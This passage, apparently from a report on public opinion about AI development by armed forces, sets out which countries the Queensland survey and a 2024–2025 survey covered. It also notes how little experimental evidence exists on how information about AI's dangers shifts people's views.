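The Queensland survey measured confidence in the armed forces to develop AI in only one country each in Africa (South Africa), Latin America (Brazil), the Middle East (Israel), South Asia (India) and Southeast Asia (Singapore). The 2024–2025 survey added Nigeria, Egypt, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, Türkiye and several Latin American countries, but had no questions about the military. Neither survey covered Russia or Ukraine, where people have seen far more of modern drone warfare than most respondents have.

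There is even less evidence on how information changes people's views. The four-country experiment tested information about targeting errors, not about extinction or rival countries. The 2022 study of warnings included Dutch people, but its published summary doesn't separate their answers about the military from Americans' answers. No experiment has yet compared how reading about AI's dangers changes which developer people prefer in different countries.
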